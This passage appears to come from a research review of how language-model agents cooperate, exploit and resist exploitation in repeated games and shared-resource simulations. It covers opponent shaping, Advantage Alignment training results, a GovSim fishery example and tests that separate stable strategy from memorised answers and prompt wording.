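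The result held for opponents that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. In Chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, it led its opponent to cooperate. The players could choose moves but not talk. As in the earlier shaping experiments, no opponent had a preference for fairness.

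### Training a model to resist

Piche and colleagues also tried to train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model family they tested greedy. Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes the learning signal for each action to

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

Here A is an advantage, or how much better an action turns out for a player than expected. Player 1 is the learner, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ makes recent rounds count more. The added term reinforces actions that help the partner when the learner has been doing better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing worse. The term therefore rewards something close to an adaptive fairness strategy, although it compares the learner's results with the learner's own expectations rather than with the partner's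 payoff.

The table gives average payoffs for Qwen-2.5-7B agents and fixed programs in Trust-and-Split and in a similar game without messages. Always asking for everything guarantees a player 82.5 in the game without messages and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split.

| Game | Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | Unconditional cooperator | Greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 |
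| No messages | Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| No messages | Advantage Alignment | Same method | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Trust-and-Split | Trained cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Same method | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Against greedy partners, the trained agents suffered small relative and absolute losses, but the greedy partners earned much less than they could have by cooperating. Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained new opponents against them, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B, and the opponents learned to cooperate. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can resist a partner looking for ways to exploit it.

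The training was less reliable than the averages suggest. Two of eight runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. Like CAPRI, the agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 103 in the silent game. The new opponents learned by trial and error from their own rewards, so the test provides little evidence about an adversary whose only goal is to do harm.

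### A greedy newcomer in a shared fishery

Retaliation is harder when several agents draw on one resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which a group of language models shares a lake, a pasture or a pollution limit. Each month the models privately choose how much to take and then discuss it. If they take too much, the resource collapses.

A greedy newcomer can profit when other agents hold back to preserve a shared resource. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double in number up to that limit. Five agents can safely take 10 tons each per month. If a newcomer replaces one of them and takes 30, the other four can save the lake only by cutting their catch to 5 each. The newcomer then catches six times as much as each of the others and three times what it would have caught by sharing equally. If the others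 keep taking 10 each, the stock recovers only to 60 tons, and the next month's catch of 70 would empty the lake.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), few models sustained the resource in GovSim, mainly because they didn't think through the long-term effects of taking too much. Since these groups ruined their own resource, their collapses are weak evidence of how they would treat an outsider. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deliberately builds each group from copies of one model, such as GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3 70B, so that differences in ability don't let one agent exploit the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* comes closer to testing exploitation by giving one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. However, that agent's advantage comes from the rules, while a greedy newcomer has to rely on the others giving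 way.

### Strategy, recall or wording

A model that holds its own in these games may have a stable strategy that responds to payoffs. It may also have recognized a famous game and reproduced the published advice, or the prompt may have happened to bring out reciprocal play. An adversary could defeat recall by disguising the game and sensitivity to wording by rephrasing it, so the difference matters for exploitation. Different experiments separate the three:

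| Experiment | If the strategy is stable | If the model recalls the game | If wording drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story and labels, same payoffs | Play stays the same | Play changes if the model no longer recognizes the game | Play changes |
| Payoffs changed so that the famous answer is wrong | Play follows the payoffs | Play follows the famous answer | No clear prediction |
| Opponent trained against the fixed model | Opponent learns to cooperate | Opponent may find a weakness | Opponent may find a weakness |

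Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their labels and the units of payment, but GPT-4 remained unforgiving. This suggests that the behavior isn't sensitive to small changes in wording, though GPT-4 could still have recognized the game from its payoffs. Affonso used random letters for the options, which doesn't rule out recognition from payoffs either, and planned tests with other cover stories but didn't run them at scale.

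Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models they tested can't have relied on memory, because no published results cover tournaments with random endings and other language models. They also point out that Gemini adapted to the chance that the game would end, while GPT-4o mini did not. But the advice to defect when a game will probably end soon appears in textbooks, so Gemini could have recalled it without recalling the result of a particular tournament.

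*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) proposes asking a model whether it recognizes the scenario. The design in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also asks whether the model can name the game, and separately has it play the original game and three variants: one with a new story, one with a new story and different numbers, and one with payoffs under which cooperating is always best. A model that still defects in the last variant is repeating a learned pattern rather than responding to the payoffs.

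There is good evidence that wording matters for at least some models. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to cooperate more when it played in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. How a prompt presents past play can matter too. Yao and colleagues' agents cooperated in larger groups when they saw each other's quantities, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent needs only the total to calculate its own profit, so this change shouldn't have affected a purely selfish player. But an agent that cares about equal shares would need the individual figures, so the result doesn't rule out a stable preference for fairness.

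Of the experiments here, only the one by Piche and colleagues both disguised the prisoner's dilemma and trained opponents against fixed models. They left the game unnamed and labeled its moves A and B. An untrained Qwen model prompted to reciprocate in this disguised game played much like tit-for-tat. The same approach did not produce robust cooperation in the two coin- and item-splitting games, where the model had to infer what counted as a defection.
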